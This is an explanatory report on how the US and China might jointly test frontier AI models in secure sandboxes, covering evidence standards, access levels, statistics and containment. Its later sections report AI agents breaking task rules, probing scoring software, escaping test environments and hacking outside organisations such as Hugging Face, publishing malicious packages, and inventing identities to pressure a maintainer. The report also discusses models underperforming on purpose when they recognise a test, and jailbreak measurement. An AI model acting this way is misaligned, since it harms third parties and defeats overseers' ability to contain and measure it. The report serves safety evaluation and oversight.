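# Secure Sandboxes for Testing Frontier AI under the Joint Oversight of Rival States

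## What a jointly overseen test environment is

A jointly overseen sandbox is a test environment in which experts could examine one state's advanced AI model under rules that a rival state has agreed to and can check. In practice, the two states are the United States and China. The models are frontier models, which the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes as highly capable general-purpose systems that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected Washington and Beijing to share best practices for testing advanced models before release (Sputnik, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). Their new dialogue has no verification mechanism, according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026), and public reporting up to late November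 2026 shows no joint test facility.

A case from 2026 shows why somebody might want a jointly overseen test environment. In April the American company Anthropic announced a model named Mythos but did not release it publicly, because it was so good at finding software vulnerabilities that a release might have set off a cybersecurity crisis. The US government and more than 40 companies and organisations got access so that they could find and prevent attacks. La Nación's *China quiso acceder al modelo de IA más avanzado de Anthropic*, citing people briefed on the conversations, reports that a representative of a Chinese think tank pressed Anthropic at a meeting in Singapore to give Beijing access too, and that Anthropic refused. It adds that the request was not an official demand of the Chinese government. By the summer, officials in Beijing feared that somebody might use Mythos and similar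 models as offensive weapons, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *China is getting more anxious about Mythos ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*.

Suppose the Chinese government stopped asking for access to an Anthropic model and asked only whether the model, working on its own, could break into a defended network and do serious damage. Handing over the model would let China find out, but it would also give China a potential cyberweapon. China would have little reason to trust a report from Anthropic or a certificate from the US government. In a jointly overseen sandbox, the model would stay under American control, and Chinese inspectors would receive an answer with enough evidence about the test to rely on it.

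### The eight parts of a sandbox

"Sandbox" is a loose word. In computer security it means a restriction on what an untrusted program may touch, while AI researchers also use it for simulators and supervised trials. Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026), in *AI Sandboxes*, propose a tighter usage. For these three researchers at Fujitsu Research of Europe, a sandbox is a controlled and instrumented environment for testing an AI system under bounded risk, with explicit means of isolating the system, monitoring it, intervening and keeping evidence. A setup with no meaningful boundary falls outside the definition, and so does one that yields no evidence. They write the apparatus as a list of eight components:

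S = (U, E, B, C, M, I, A, R)

Their own illustration is a warehouse robot that grips real loads on a test stand. The scheme carries over to a language-model agent, meaning a language model together with software that lets it run commands, read the results and choose the next step. For the question about cyberattacks, the components might look like this:

| Symbol | Component | In a cyberattack test of a language-model agent |
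|---|---|---|
| U | System under test | The model, its standing instructions and the software through which it uses tools |
| E | Environment | A mock company network with servers, user accounts and working defences |
| B | Boundary | Separate hardware, no route to the internet, passwords that work only inside |
| C | Controllable inputs | The tasks, the planted vulnerabilities, the tools on offer, the time allowed |
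| M | Monitors | Recordings of every command, every network packet and every change on a server |
| I | Interventions | Ways to cancel the agent's permissions, freeze it or cut the power |
| A | Evidence | Preserved transcripts, packet recordings, software versions and scoring records |
| R | Residual risk | Routes out that nobody closed, and attacks that nobody tried |

The two sides could already disagree about the first row. The system under test includes more than the model, and an agent that fails with a poor set of tools may succeed with a better one, so the two sides would have to agree on the whole package before the test began. The inputs need similar care. Singh and colleagues distinguish the inputs that testers could have used from the suite they ran, and a report of "no successful attack" covers only the suite.

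A test in such an environment produces a conditional claim, which Singh and colleagues state as follows: in sandbox S, under assumptions Λ, with interventions I and measurement procedure M, the system U has property P over the tests executed, with a stated uncertainty. This result supports a claim D about the world outside the sandbox only to the extent that the assumptions Λ justify the inference. In the Mythos case, P might be that the agent failed to take over the mock network in two hundred attempts, and D that it could not take over a provincial electricity grid. The step from P to D depends on six conditions. The mock network has to resemble a real one in the respects that matter (fidelity), and the attempts have to include the relevant kinds of attack (coverage). The monitors must be able to detect a success if one occurs (observability). The boundary must have held during the run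 (containment), and behaviour in the test must carry over to the field (transfer). Somebody must also have settled who may review the records and how they enter a decision (governance).

Singh and colleagues add a rule for how much a given body of evidence can support. They grade the evidence on fifteen dimensions, among them observability, containment and reproducibility, using the scale Absent < Weak < Moderate < Strong. Write e(d) for the grade on dimension d, and Rel(D) for the dimensions whose failure would sink claim D. The support for the claim then has a ceiling:

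L(D) = the minimum of e(d) over all d in Rel(D)

One worked case concerns agents that operate mock websites and mock software tools. With complete logs and fixed versions, observability and reproducibility can both be rated Strong. For the claim that the agent is safe to use with real accounts, however, the ceiling drops to Absent. The experiment provides no evidence on whether permission controls would restrain the agent in a real account, so more runs of the same test would not raise the ceiling.

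The rule does not give a probability of safety. Singh and colleagues concede that even Strong grades throughout would not prove a claim, and the grades in their examples are their own judgements. Still, the rule is useful between rivals because two delegations are more likely to agree on whether the network recordings are complete than on whether a model is "safe". *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) likewise examines how governance goals can become concrete, checkable claims. The hard part is then choosing Rel(D). Singh and colleagues derive that list from the threat in question and from applicable standards, and ask testers to state any remaining judgement openly. Two rival states may share few such standards, so they would have to negotiate much of the list.

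### Benchmarks, cyber ranges and regulatory sandboxes

Three existing things look like a jointly overseen sandbox and do only part of its work.

A benchmark fixes a set of tasks, a protocol and a way of scoring so that people can compare systems. If Beijing sent Anthropic a list of security problems and Anthropic sent back a score, that would be a benchmark. The score would have little bearing on what an agent might do over many hours inside a live network, and Beijing could not verify that the score was genuine.

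A cyber range, a contained network in which people practise attack and defence or run security experiments, comes much closer to a jointly overseen test environment. A range could supply the environment, much of the boundary and many of the monitors, and it already produces the packet recordings and attack traces that a reviewer would want. However, those traces do not show which model produced them, and a suspicious inspector will ask about that early.

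A regulatory sandbox is a legal arrangement in which an authority lets a firm try out a product under supervision. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority runs one, and the EU AI Act provides for others. Such a sandbox is defined by permissions and procedures, and Singh and colleagues warn against mistaking participation for technical validation. It also requires a regulator with authority over the firm. China has no such authority over Anthropic, and the United States has none over a laboratory in Hangzhou, so joint oversight has to rest on agreement rather than domestic law.

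### Three parties, four demands

The developer is the company that built the model. The host is the state in whose jurisdiction the developer works, and the inspector is the rival state that wants assurance, or a body acting for it.

The developer and the host government have different interests, even when both are American. The Business Times reports that in June 2026 the US Commerce Secretary ordered Anthropic to obtain licences before providing two of its frontier models to foreign entities anywhere, and that the company temporarily disabled the models before reaching a resolution. Anthropic was also challenging in court a ban on federal use of its technology. A developer in that position may want to keep some things from its own government's testers, and when the host makes promises abroad, it cannot assume the developer will cooperate.

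The United States would also act as inspector. Bessent has spoken of "dangerous" Chinese models being used for cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, so Washington has its own reasons to test Chinese models. American testers can run many of them without a joint facility, since the developers publish them for anyone to download. The joint sandbox matters for models that developers on either side keep closed.

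Four demands then fall on the design:

1. The model must not get out. Testers will have told the agent to break into things, and a gap in the boundary could turn the exercise into a real attack.
2. The model must not be stolen. A test that leaves the inspector with a copy is, for the host, worse than no test.
3. The test must not leak. A developer who knows the tasks beforehand can prepare the model for them. A serious cyber test may also contain vulnerabilities that only the inspector knows about, and whoever reads the test acquires them.
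4. A party that trusts neither the developer nor the host must be able to believe the result.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board addresses some of these demands when it asks for ways to verify claims about frontier AI without compromising the security of the system or proprietary information, a difficulty it calls the "transparency-security tradeoff". The fourth demand sets joint testing apart from ordinary testing. Singh and colleagues consider attackers who corrupt the record of an experiment so that a claim looks better supported than it is, but in a joint environment the suspected attacker may be the host, who controls the building.

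Under their ceiling rule, a corrupted record raises L(D) only if it raises every dimension at the minimum. Forging better logs doesn't raise L(D) if the evidence about containment is weaker. An inspector can therefore prevent the host from raising L(D) through forgery by controlling the evidence on the weakest dimension. The host might still quietly narrow the claim or drop a relevant dimension from the list. Singh and colleagues treat this as a separate kind of corruption, which reviewers must catch by checking the claim's scope.

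The demands also conflict with one another, for example over the test transcripts. To believe the result, the inspector would like a full record of what the agent tried, including each command and reply. But developers can train a new model on the outputs of an existing one, and Anthropic has accused Chinese developers, including Alibaba's Qwen team, of improperly using Claude's outputs in this way, according to The Business Times. A transcript of a successful run may also serve as instructions for the attack. So the more fully the host meets the fourth demand, the less fully it can meet the second. The host could release only a "yes" or "no", which would leave nothing to copy, but the inspector could not tell an honest "no" from one produced by a rigged scoring program. Inspectors might read the transcripts on site and leave with an agreed summary, which would reduce the conflict but not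 remove it, because people remember what they read.

### Weights, hashes and encryption keys

Much of the rest turns on three objects, all of them just numbers in computer files.

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Someone who steals a copy of them can run the model on suitable computers and train away the developer's restrictions. The original weights stay in place, so the owner may not notice the theft.

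A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. A standard procedure takes a file W of any size and computes a string of fixed length, h = H(W). SHA-256, a common method, produces a string of 64 characters. Changing a single weight slightly gives an entirely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to reconstruct the file from its hash or to construct a second file with the same hash. The host can therefore give the inspector h and keep W. If the host later presents a file as the same model, the two sides can compute its hash on a machine they both accept and compare it with h.

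An inspector who receives only a hash of the model can check less than a normal reviewer could. Singh and colleagues include both hashes and model weights among the records that let somebody repeat an experiment. A host that guards its weights will release only the hash, so the inspector cannot repeat the test at home and would need a right to return and repeat it on site. A hash also doesn't show how a model behaves, since two models that differ in one rounding digit may act alike and still have unrelated hashes. A matching hash identifies a file but doesn't show that the test computer was running it.

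An encryption key is a secret number used to make a file unreadable and to make it readable again. Once the host has encrypted the weights, protecting them mostly means protecting the key, and the disk could even sit in the rival's building. The inspector can use the same method for the third demand, delivering its tasks encrypted and releasing the key only when the run begins. But an ordinary processor has to work on decrypted data, so whoever controls the machine can then try to read both the weights and the tasks. Engineers try to prevent this with secure enclaves, which are hardware-protected areas of a computer that shield code and data from the machine's owner.

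Keys can also be used to sign files. A signing key has two halves. The private half produces a signature, and anyone with the public half can check it. A recording device that holds its own private half could sign the log of a test as it writes it, and the inspector could detect any later change to the log by checking the signature. Anyone who obtained the private half could sign a false log that would pass the same check, so the inspector would want to know who built the device and who has handled it since.

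## What is tested and how much access the test needs

A complete, signed log is of little use if the two sides never agreed what the test should establish. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, name three difficulties for countries that want to evaluate each other's models: testing the correct model, keeping the process secure for both countries, and running an evaluation that works. Better hardware may help with the first two. But they warn that the science of evaluation is still young, so evaluators may be unable to test for many important properties even if engineers solve everything else.

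### From a worry to a checkable claim

Take Beijing's fear that somebody might use Mythos or a similar model as a weapon. No laboratory can test it as it stands, because it depends on who gets hold of the model and what they want. A laboratory can test something narrower:

> Model version M gains administrator rights in fewer than 5% of attempts when it starts inside this mock network without a password and has these tools and at most 100 million tokens per attempt.

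Tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes, and testers use them to measure how much work it did. Changing any phrase in the claim could change the result.

In December 2026 the AI Security Institute, a British government body, published a result close to this form. Its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers three models from the American developer OpenAI. The institute ran them on Zero Energy, a cyber range that imitates a company's network and has no deliberately planted way in. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the agents began on a machine with network access but no login credentials and had to recover the hash of the administrator's password in the company's research domain. They received no guidance beyond that objective. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity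 simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, GPT-6 Astra in all 11 completed runs, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol in none. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168.

Any claim based on the tally should include the test conditions. The institute ran the models with their cyber safeguards off and with no internet connection. The network had automated protection but no human defenders, cloud services or real users. One Windows security feature was off, and the software lacked recent patches. A router error also gave the models unintended access to internal servers from the start. Help Net Security reports that Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team.

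A model that fails a test can sometimes pass it with a larger token budget. When the AI Security Institute gave Anthropic's Mythos Preview 100 million tokens on earlier ranges, performance was still rising at the limit. A failure therefore applies only to the budget tested. It also applies only to the version tested. Mythos Preview at first could not complete a range called Cooling Tower, but the AI Security Institute later received a newer version of the model, which completed both of the institute's ranges. An inspector's record of the earlier failure would still have been accurate, but only for a version that the developer had already superseded.

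### What current tests look like

Besides whole ranges, the AI Security Institute has a set of narrow cyber tasks, such as exploiting a flaw in a website or working out what an unfamiliar program does. On 70 of these tasks, with five attempts per task and 2.5 million tokens per attempt, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the most cyber-capable models released four months earlier. GLM-5.2 is open-weight, meaning its developer has published the weights.

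Some testers use real software. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model found and exploited several zero-days (vulnerabilities unknown to the software's makers), including one in a widely used database system. The security company withheld the technical details because some of the flaws may still be present in systems in use. A joint test on real software would be more realistic than one on a mock network but much harder to agree on, because the log of a successful run would put other people's databases at risk.

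In biology and chemistry, testers ask knowledge questions and also watch whether a model helps people without training to do laboratory work. Britain published results of both kinds in December 2025. According to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, AI systems outperformed PhD-level researchers on scientific knowledge tests and helped non-experts succeed at laboratory work that would previously have been beyond them. The laboratory result is closer to what a government fears, but it is harder to turn into a claim with a threshold. Testers need one group of novices with the model and one without, and the claim concerns the difference between their success rates. Say that 15 out of 50 succeed in each group. The 95% margin of error on the difference is then

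1.96 × √(2 × 0.3 × 0.7 / 50) ≈ 0.18

or 18 percentage points. A study that found no benefit at all could not rule out a considerable one.

Safeguard tests measure whether the developer's protections stop a user from getting dangerous help, regardless of what the model could do without them. One measure is how long experts need to find a universal jailbreak, a general method for bypassing a model's safety rules. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology reports that this time rose roughly 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours, although testers could still bypass every system. Another measure is the share of disguised requests that the model refuses. In 2026 OpenAI reported 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra on its own cyber jailbreak evaluations, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

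A refusal rate of 91.5% can still leave a persistent user with a good chance of success. If each disguised request had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, someone with ten tries would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.915^10, or about 59%. Real tries are not independent, and the developer may cut off a suspicious account after the third, so this figure only illustrates how quickly small failure rates add up. The safeguards also apply only to customers, and would not restrain the developer's own government if the developer gave it a version without them. A Chinese inspector would therefore learn something from a safeguard test about the risk from criminals with a subscription, but very little about the risk from an American intelligence agency.

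Evaluators also test for behaviour outside authorized scope, where an agent does something its instructions forbid. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes a 2026 study in which models had to find hidden strings in simulated systems under explicit rules. All five models broke the rules in some runs without being prompted to, from 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475). They looked up solutions online, probed the scoring software and attacked machines outside the target. One wrote code and ran it on an outside service to reach the institute's own testing infrastructure. The institute treats the rates as lower bounds because its automated monitor may have missed cases. Questioning the models afterwards was a poor substitute for monitoring, since they described their behaviour as wrong in fewer than half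 of the cases.

Two findings about GPT-6 Astra show how much a claim that a model stays within its authorized scope depends on the test setting. OpenAI reported that Astra did this better than GPT-5.6 Sol, based on evidence that included a simulation with more than 54,000 internal tasks for its coding agent. In September 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that, in its simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (attacks that reach a target through software it depends on) more often than earlier OpenAI models. Both findings can be true, because an agent may behave better in ordinary programming work and worse during a hacking exercise. In a negotiation, the host would probably offer the programming tasks and the inspector would probably insist on the hacking exercise.

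### Four kinds of access

How much an inspector can learn from any of these tests depends on what the host lets the inspector do to the model. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classifies access as black-box, grey-box or white-box, from least to most access. Four arrangements are worth comparing for a test between rivals.

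| Access | What the inspector can do | What it can reveal | What it costs the host in secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send inputs and read outputs, sometimes with the model's written reasoning | Abilities that ordinary prompting brings out, and gaps in the protections | Samples of the model's behaviour |
| Safeguards removed | The same, on a version that does not refuse, with the filters off | Something closer to the upper limit of the model's ability | Hazardous answers, and temporary use of a model that would help with an attack |
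| Further training | Train the model on the inspector's own data | Abilities that prompting leaves dormant | Knowledge of how the protections give way |
| White-box | Read and alter the model's internal states | Hidden abilities or behaviour that inputs and outputs never show | Design secrets and, at worst, the weights |

Charnock and colleagues classify testing a model without safeguards as black-box access, since the tester still sees only outputs. Between rivals, it differs enough from testing an ordinary model to be treated separately. If an ordinary model refuses to attack a mock network, the tester cannot tell whether it was able to. Removing the safeguards resolves much of this ambiguity, and Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) likewise argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that establishing an upper limit on a system's risk depends on testing versions without safeguards. But the host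 then has to let a rival's experts use a model that will follow their instructions. The host could restrict them to agreed tasks inside the sandbox, but this would also limit what they might discover.

Further training, usually called fine-tuning, can reveal more than prompting. A model may have learned something about a dangerous subject that none of the inspector's prompts bring out, and a modest amount of training on related examples may expose it. Charnock and colleagues consider fine-tuning a more reliable guide to the upper limit of a model's abilities than prompting alone. It also helps the inspector judge what a thief could do with stolen weights, because the thief could fine-tune the model too. The training data and methods that worked must then be kept secret, because others could use them to undo the model's protections.

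With white-box access, inspectors see the numbers the model computes on the way to an answer (activations) and the numbers that show how a change in each weight would alter the output (gradients). They might find signs of deception, or of an ability that the model is not displaying. But this access also creates a serious risk of leaking the model's design or weights. Researchers have worked out parts of a model's design from only the probabilities it assigned to possible next words. Charnock and colleagues write that an evaluator with activations and gradients might recover internal parameters or even weights.

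They think safeguards from other industries, such as temporary accounts, on-site work, personnel screening and non-disclosure agreements, can probably reduce such risks. This is plausible for the evaluators they have in mind, who work for companies and institutes and want to be invited back. It is less plausible for a rival state, because Anthropic could sue a consultancy that leaked its secrets but could do very little to a Chinese ministry. Protection against a rival state would have to come mostly from measures that physically limit what leaves the room.

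Access also includes time. Charnock and colleagues note that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, while the outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. The British institute tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November 2026, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. A few days can be enough for an evaluator who arrives with a finished range and finds that the model solves it, but not for one who must design new tests, repair broken ones and investigate why a model failed.

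Brundage and colleagues tie the conclusions an auditor may draw to the level of access. At the lowest of their four levels, a few weeks of testing through an interface could let an auditor say it found no evidence that the model reliably helps with novel cyberattacks. Such an audit cannot detect intentional concealment or abilities that need sophisticated elicitation. They describe their highest level as "treaty-grade" and have US-China agreements in mind. It includes inspection of weights and training data, hardware checks and unannounced visits, and in January 2026 they considered it infeasible. Their rough cost estimates run from $300,000–$600,000 for an engagement at the lowest level to several million dollars a year at the higher ones. Either government could afford that, but exposing secrets is a greater obstacle.

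### What 300 failures would show

Suppose the two sides settle on a version without safeguards, and the model fails every time. How reassuring this is depends on the number of attempts. Let p be the true probability that one attempt succeeds. If attempts are independent, the probability that n of them all fail is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring. For 300 attempts:

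(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

If all 300 attempts fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1%, the upper bound at 95% confidence. When all n attempts fail, this bound is approximately 3/n. Twelve straight failures leave a bound of 22%, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000.

Showing that a model has a dangerous capability costs much less than showing that it lacks one. By the same arithmetic, GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 runs put its success rate on Zero Energy above 78%, with 95% confidence. If 300 runs each cost as much as that model's median run, the total would be about $50,000, and the runs would take roughly a week with thirty copies of the range in parallel. Failed runs may well cost more, since they continue until the budget is gone.

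The parties have to agree on the number of runs, or at least the rule for stopping, before testing begins, because a party that could stop at any time would stop when the results suited it. To claim with 95% confidence that the success rate is below 5%, testers need 59 failures in a row, or 93 runs in total if they allow one success. The AI Security Institute's optstop tool continues testing where uncertainty is high and stops where an estimate is precise or stable enough. Two rivals could adopt such a rule if they fixed its settings before the first run.

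Whether a 1% success rate is low enough depends on the attacker. At $168 an attempt, an attacker would expect to spend about $16,800 per success, which is little for a state. On a real network, 99 failed attempts might alert the defenders, but Zero Energy had no human defenders. The threshold in the claim therefore has to come from an estimate of how many attempts an attacker could afford and make without being stopped, rather than from a round number that both delegations find tolerable.

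The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent, but runs on one range share all of its defects. The router error in Zero Energy affected every attempt. A defect that makes a task impossible would be worse for an inspector. In the British study of rule-breaking, a configuration mistake made one task impossible to solve. Three hundred runs of that task would have produced three hundred failures and a misleadingly low upper bound on the model's success rate. Testers can guard against this by showing that a person or a model can solve the task. They could not do so in advance for Zero Energy. British experts had reviewed the design without finding a complete route to the goal, Diario TI reports. If the institute had tested only GPT-5.6 Sol, nobody would have known whether the model was too weak or the task was impossible.

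### When failure is not inability

Even with a sound task, 300 failures bound only the success rate of the model as the testers used it. Elicitation means getting a model to show the most it can do, and there is no known point at which it is complete. Better tools, a larger budget, a different instruction or a human partner might each raise the score. The institute calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Incomplete elicitation is the main objection to a conclusion based on a model's failure, though it does little to weaken one based on a success. The host also has a strong reason to put little effort into elicitation, because it wants the model to look harmless.

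A model may also behave differently if it recognizes that it is being tested. Charnock and colleagues mention that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, raised this possibility about the low rates of deception it had measured in Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a test of dangerous ability, the model might underperform on purpose. If it recognizes a fraction r of the n runs and deliberately fails those, only n(1 − r) runs are informative. With r at 0.9, the 300 runs shrink to 30, and the upper bound on the success rate rises from 1% to about 9.5%. If the model recognizes every run, the test gives no upper bound. The inspector does not know r and so cannot correct the bound, and adding runs helps little. Going from 300 to 3,000 would only restore the original bound, and only if the model still failed to recognize a tenth of the runs.

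Access to the model's written reasoning may help inspectors distinguish a refusal or a half-hearted attempt from a real limit on the model's ability. Further training and white-box methods may help more. Each of these requires a level of access further down the table and places a greater burden on the host.

Successes need checking too. A model that extracts the answer from the scoring software has not shown that it can break into the network, so counting the run as a successful attack would overstate the ability described in the claim. The inspector may still want to know that the model could do this.

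### Which tests rivals could share

Even if both sides want good elicitation and realistic tasks, they face a problem because the best test materials are partly instructions. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) identifies four risks for a state that works with a rival on technical safety. The work might advance dangerous capabilities worldwide, benefit the rival's capabilities more than the state's own, expose secrets about another strategic technology (such as the weak points of national digital infrastructure), or give the rival an opportunity for sabotage, for instance through a backdoor in jointly built software.

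Bucknall and colleagues judge that rivals could cooperate more easily on verification methods and common protocols than on infrastructure and evaluations. These are expert judgements about broad areas, and the researchers do not conclude that rivals should avoid working together on infrastructure or evaluations. The risks look quite different from one part of a test to another.

The procedure is the easiest part to share, because the form of the claim, the number of runs, the stopping rule and the list of records to keep all codify things that both sides already know. General evaluation software is similarly easy to share. Bucknall and colleagues consider one example, the British institute's Inspect, unlikely to expose sensitive information. Shared software could still contain a backdoor, and for verification tools Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the code in the open and rewarding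 anyone who finds a flaw.

Tests of behaviour outside authorized scope also look promising. Such a test might consist of a programming task, a rule against touching other servers and a monitor that detects violations, little of which would help anyone build a weapon. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) includes a model's ability to evade its human operator among the dangers for which the two countries could usefully share testing approaches. Sheehan concedes that testing for a capability can come close to building it. His rule of thumb is to compare the gains in safety and capability, and he thinks Americans would probably want even an adversary to adopt a technique that makes a model 25% safer and 2% more capable.

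When testing safeguards, the two sides could exchange categories of forbidden requests and overall refusal rates. They would be less comfortable exchanging working jailbreaks, because anyone who had them could bypass the safeguards on the host's released product until the developer fixed it.

Cyber and biological tests are harder to divide. The floor plan of a fictional company reveals little, but vulnerabilities that an inspector has kept private reveal a great deal, and so may a large set of attack tasks with automatic scoring. Bucknall and colleagues point out that a quantitative measure of a dangerous ability could guide someone trying to produce it. A developer could also train a model on the tasks until it passed. In biology, the hazard may lie in the marking scheme, because testers who grade each step of a dangerous procedure need to write down the correct steps, and that list is a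 protocol for carrying it out.

Elicitation methods are the most sensitive because they also work outside the test. In a mild example from Bucknall and colleagues, testers found that telling a language model to "think step by step" improved its performance on many tasks, and some developers then added the instruction to their products. Tools that doubled a model's success rate on a hacking test might do the same for a rival's model in real use.

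A model's failure on a test is informative only if the test used strong elicitation, but neither side wants to show the other its best elicitation methods. The host may copy any methods the inspector brings, but if the host supplies the methods, the inspector cannot tell how hard the host tried. A rehearsal on an open-weight model such as GLM-5.2, which each side can run on its own computers, would partly solve this. The host's team would have to reach an agreed score on that model before the secret test began. If the inspector's team had privately scored much higher, the inspector would know that the host's methods were poor. The rehearsal would show that the host's team was competent, but not that it tried as hard when testing the model it wanted to protect.

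## Keeping the model inside the test environment

Testing a model without safeguards best shows the limit of its ability, but that version is also the most dangerous if it escapes. Because testers have deliberately weakened the model's restraint, the test environment has to be the main barrier. In 2026, that barrier failed or turned out not to exist in tests run by some of the most experienced organisations in the field.

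### The incidents of 2026

The most serious case began at OpenAI in July, during tests of several models with reduced safeguards. The models were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a software flaw to retrieve a secret string. The agents should have had no internet access and no contact with one another. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), their sandboxes could reach an internal service that supplied software packages and had its own internet connection. Agents found previously unknown vulnerabilities in the service and used it to exchange messages and get online. From 11 July, looking for solutions to their tasks, they broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets.

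In late May an internal OpenAI team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the people who dealt with a breakdown of the package service in early July did not know how significant this was. They rebuilt the service, the tests resumed, and by 8 July agents were reaching the internet again. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, eight days after the break-in at Hugging Face had begun. The company also had a monitor that checks models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but had not applied it to these tests. It estimates that its present monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face, though it made this estimate after studying the attack.

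The security company Irregular built test environments for several American developers, who believed they were sealed. A misconfiguration had left the environments connected to the internet, so models needed no unknown vulnerability to leave them. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed six runs, out of 141,006 reviewed, in which Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. In one run, Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software registry, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. A later assessment by Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed.

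Models from Meta and OpenAI also compromised outside organisations during tests with Irregular, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* reports that Meta has confirmed that its model Muse Spark 1.1 exploited a weakness at an unnamed company, but has not released a full incident report. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces all the disclosures to one evaluation scenario, in which the name of a fictional company matched a real web domain. This seems inconsistent with Anthropic's account, in which the first three incidents came from three different scenarios.

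Anthropic also changed its mind about the cause. In July it said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than a model failure, because the prompts had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access. It now thinks the models' reasoning was biased towards believing this despite considerable evidence against it. In a simulated replication, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30%. Anthropic points out that properly sealing the test environment would have prevented the incidents, but testers should not expect a newer model to stop by itself if the environment is not sealed.

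The AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately connected its agents to the internet so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute tested seven models on two cyber ranges, and in ten of the 122 runs agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent invented online identities to pressure the maintainer of a public software project into accepting malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

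Unsolvable tasks contributed to agents overstepping their limits at both OpenAI and AISI. No OpenAI model had ever solved any of 198 ExploitGym tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages during the attack. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that no solution existed within the rules, although agents also overstepped in other runs with correct instructions. Checking that a task is solvable therefore helps contain the agent as well as protect the measurement.

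| Tests | Internet access intended? | Controls that were missing | Changes since |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal tests | No | A package service with no way out, live monitoring, prompt escalation of early warnings | More isolated sandboxes, compulsory monitoring of reasoning for the most capable models, clearer rules on who can stop and restart a run |
| Irregular's tests for developers | No | A check of the seal before each run, live monitoring | Anthropic asks outside testers for both, and Irregular is expanding its manual review |
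| AISI's cyber ranges | Yes | Limits on where agents could connect, monitoring built for the test, explicit limits on the task | Finer network controls, live monitoring, checks that tasks are solvable |

AISI found unsanctioned actions in 8% of its runs, while Anthropic's first count works out at one run in 23,500. In a joint test of 300 runs, AISI's rate would produce about 25 runs with an incident, and Anthropic's would give a 1.3% chance of a single one. Neither rate is a forecast, because AISI counted attempts on ranges with an open connection, whereas Anthropic counted successful break-ins among runs that might have had an open connection. Planners of a joint test could not rely on a low average across a developer's past runs, because the configuration of their own test matters so much.

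### Six layers

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. Adding layers helps only if a single fault cannot disable all of them.

The innermost layer is usually a virtual machine, a simulated computer running on a real one. An agent that takes complete control of it still controls nothing else. Containers, a lighter form of isolation between processes, share the operating system of the machine underneath, so, as Singh and colleagues note, their security also depends on how that machine is configured. Both assume that the isolating software has no flaw the agent can find, which is a strong assumption about a model chosen for its skill at finding flaws. No agent tried to break out of AISI's virtual machines in July, and the damage was done through the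 connection that the testers had opened. Isolation reduces realism only slightly when the target is an office network, which often runs on virtual machines anyway, but more when the target is a power station's control equipment.

Anthropic now asks outside testers to have the model look for ways out of the sandbox before the evaluation begins, first by studying the configuration and then by trying to escape. The testers supervise the model closely and give it no internet access, and ideally they run it inside a second sandbox. A joint facility could do the same, but the model might find an unknown flaw in commercial software that both countries use. The delegations would have to agree beforehand to report any such flaw to the software's maker, or one of them might keep it for use in cyberattacks.

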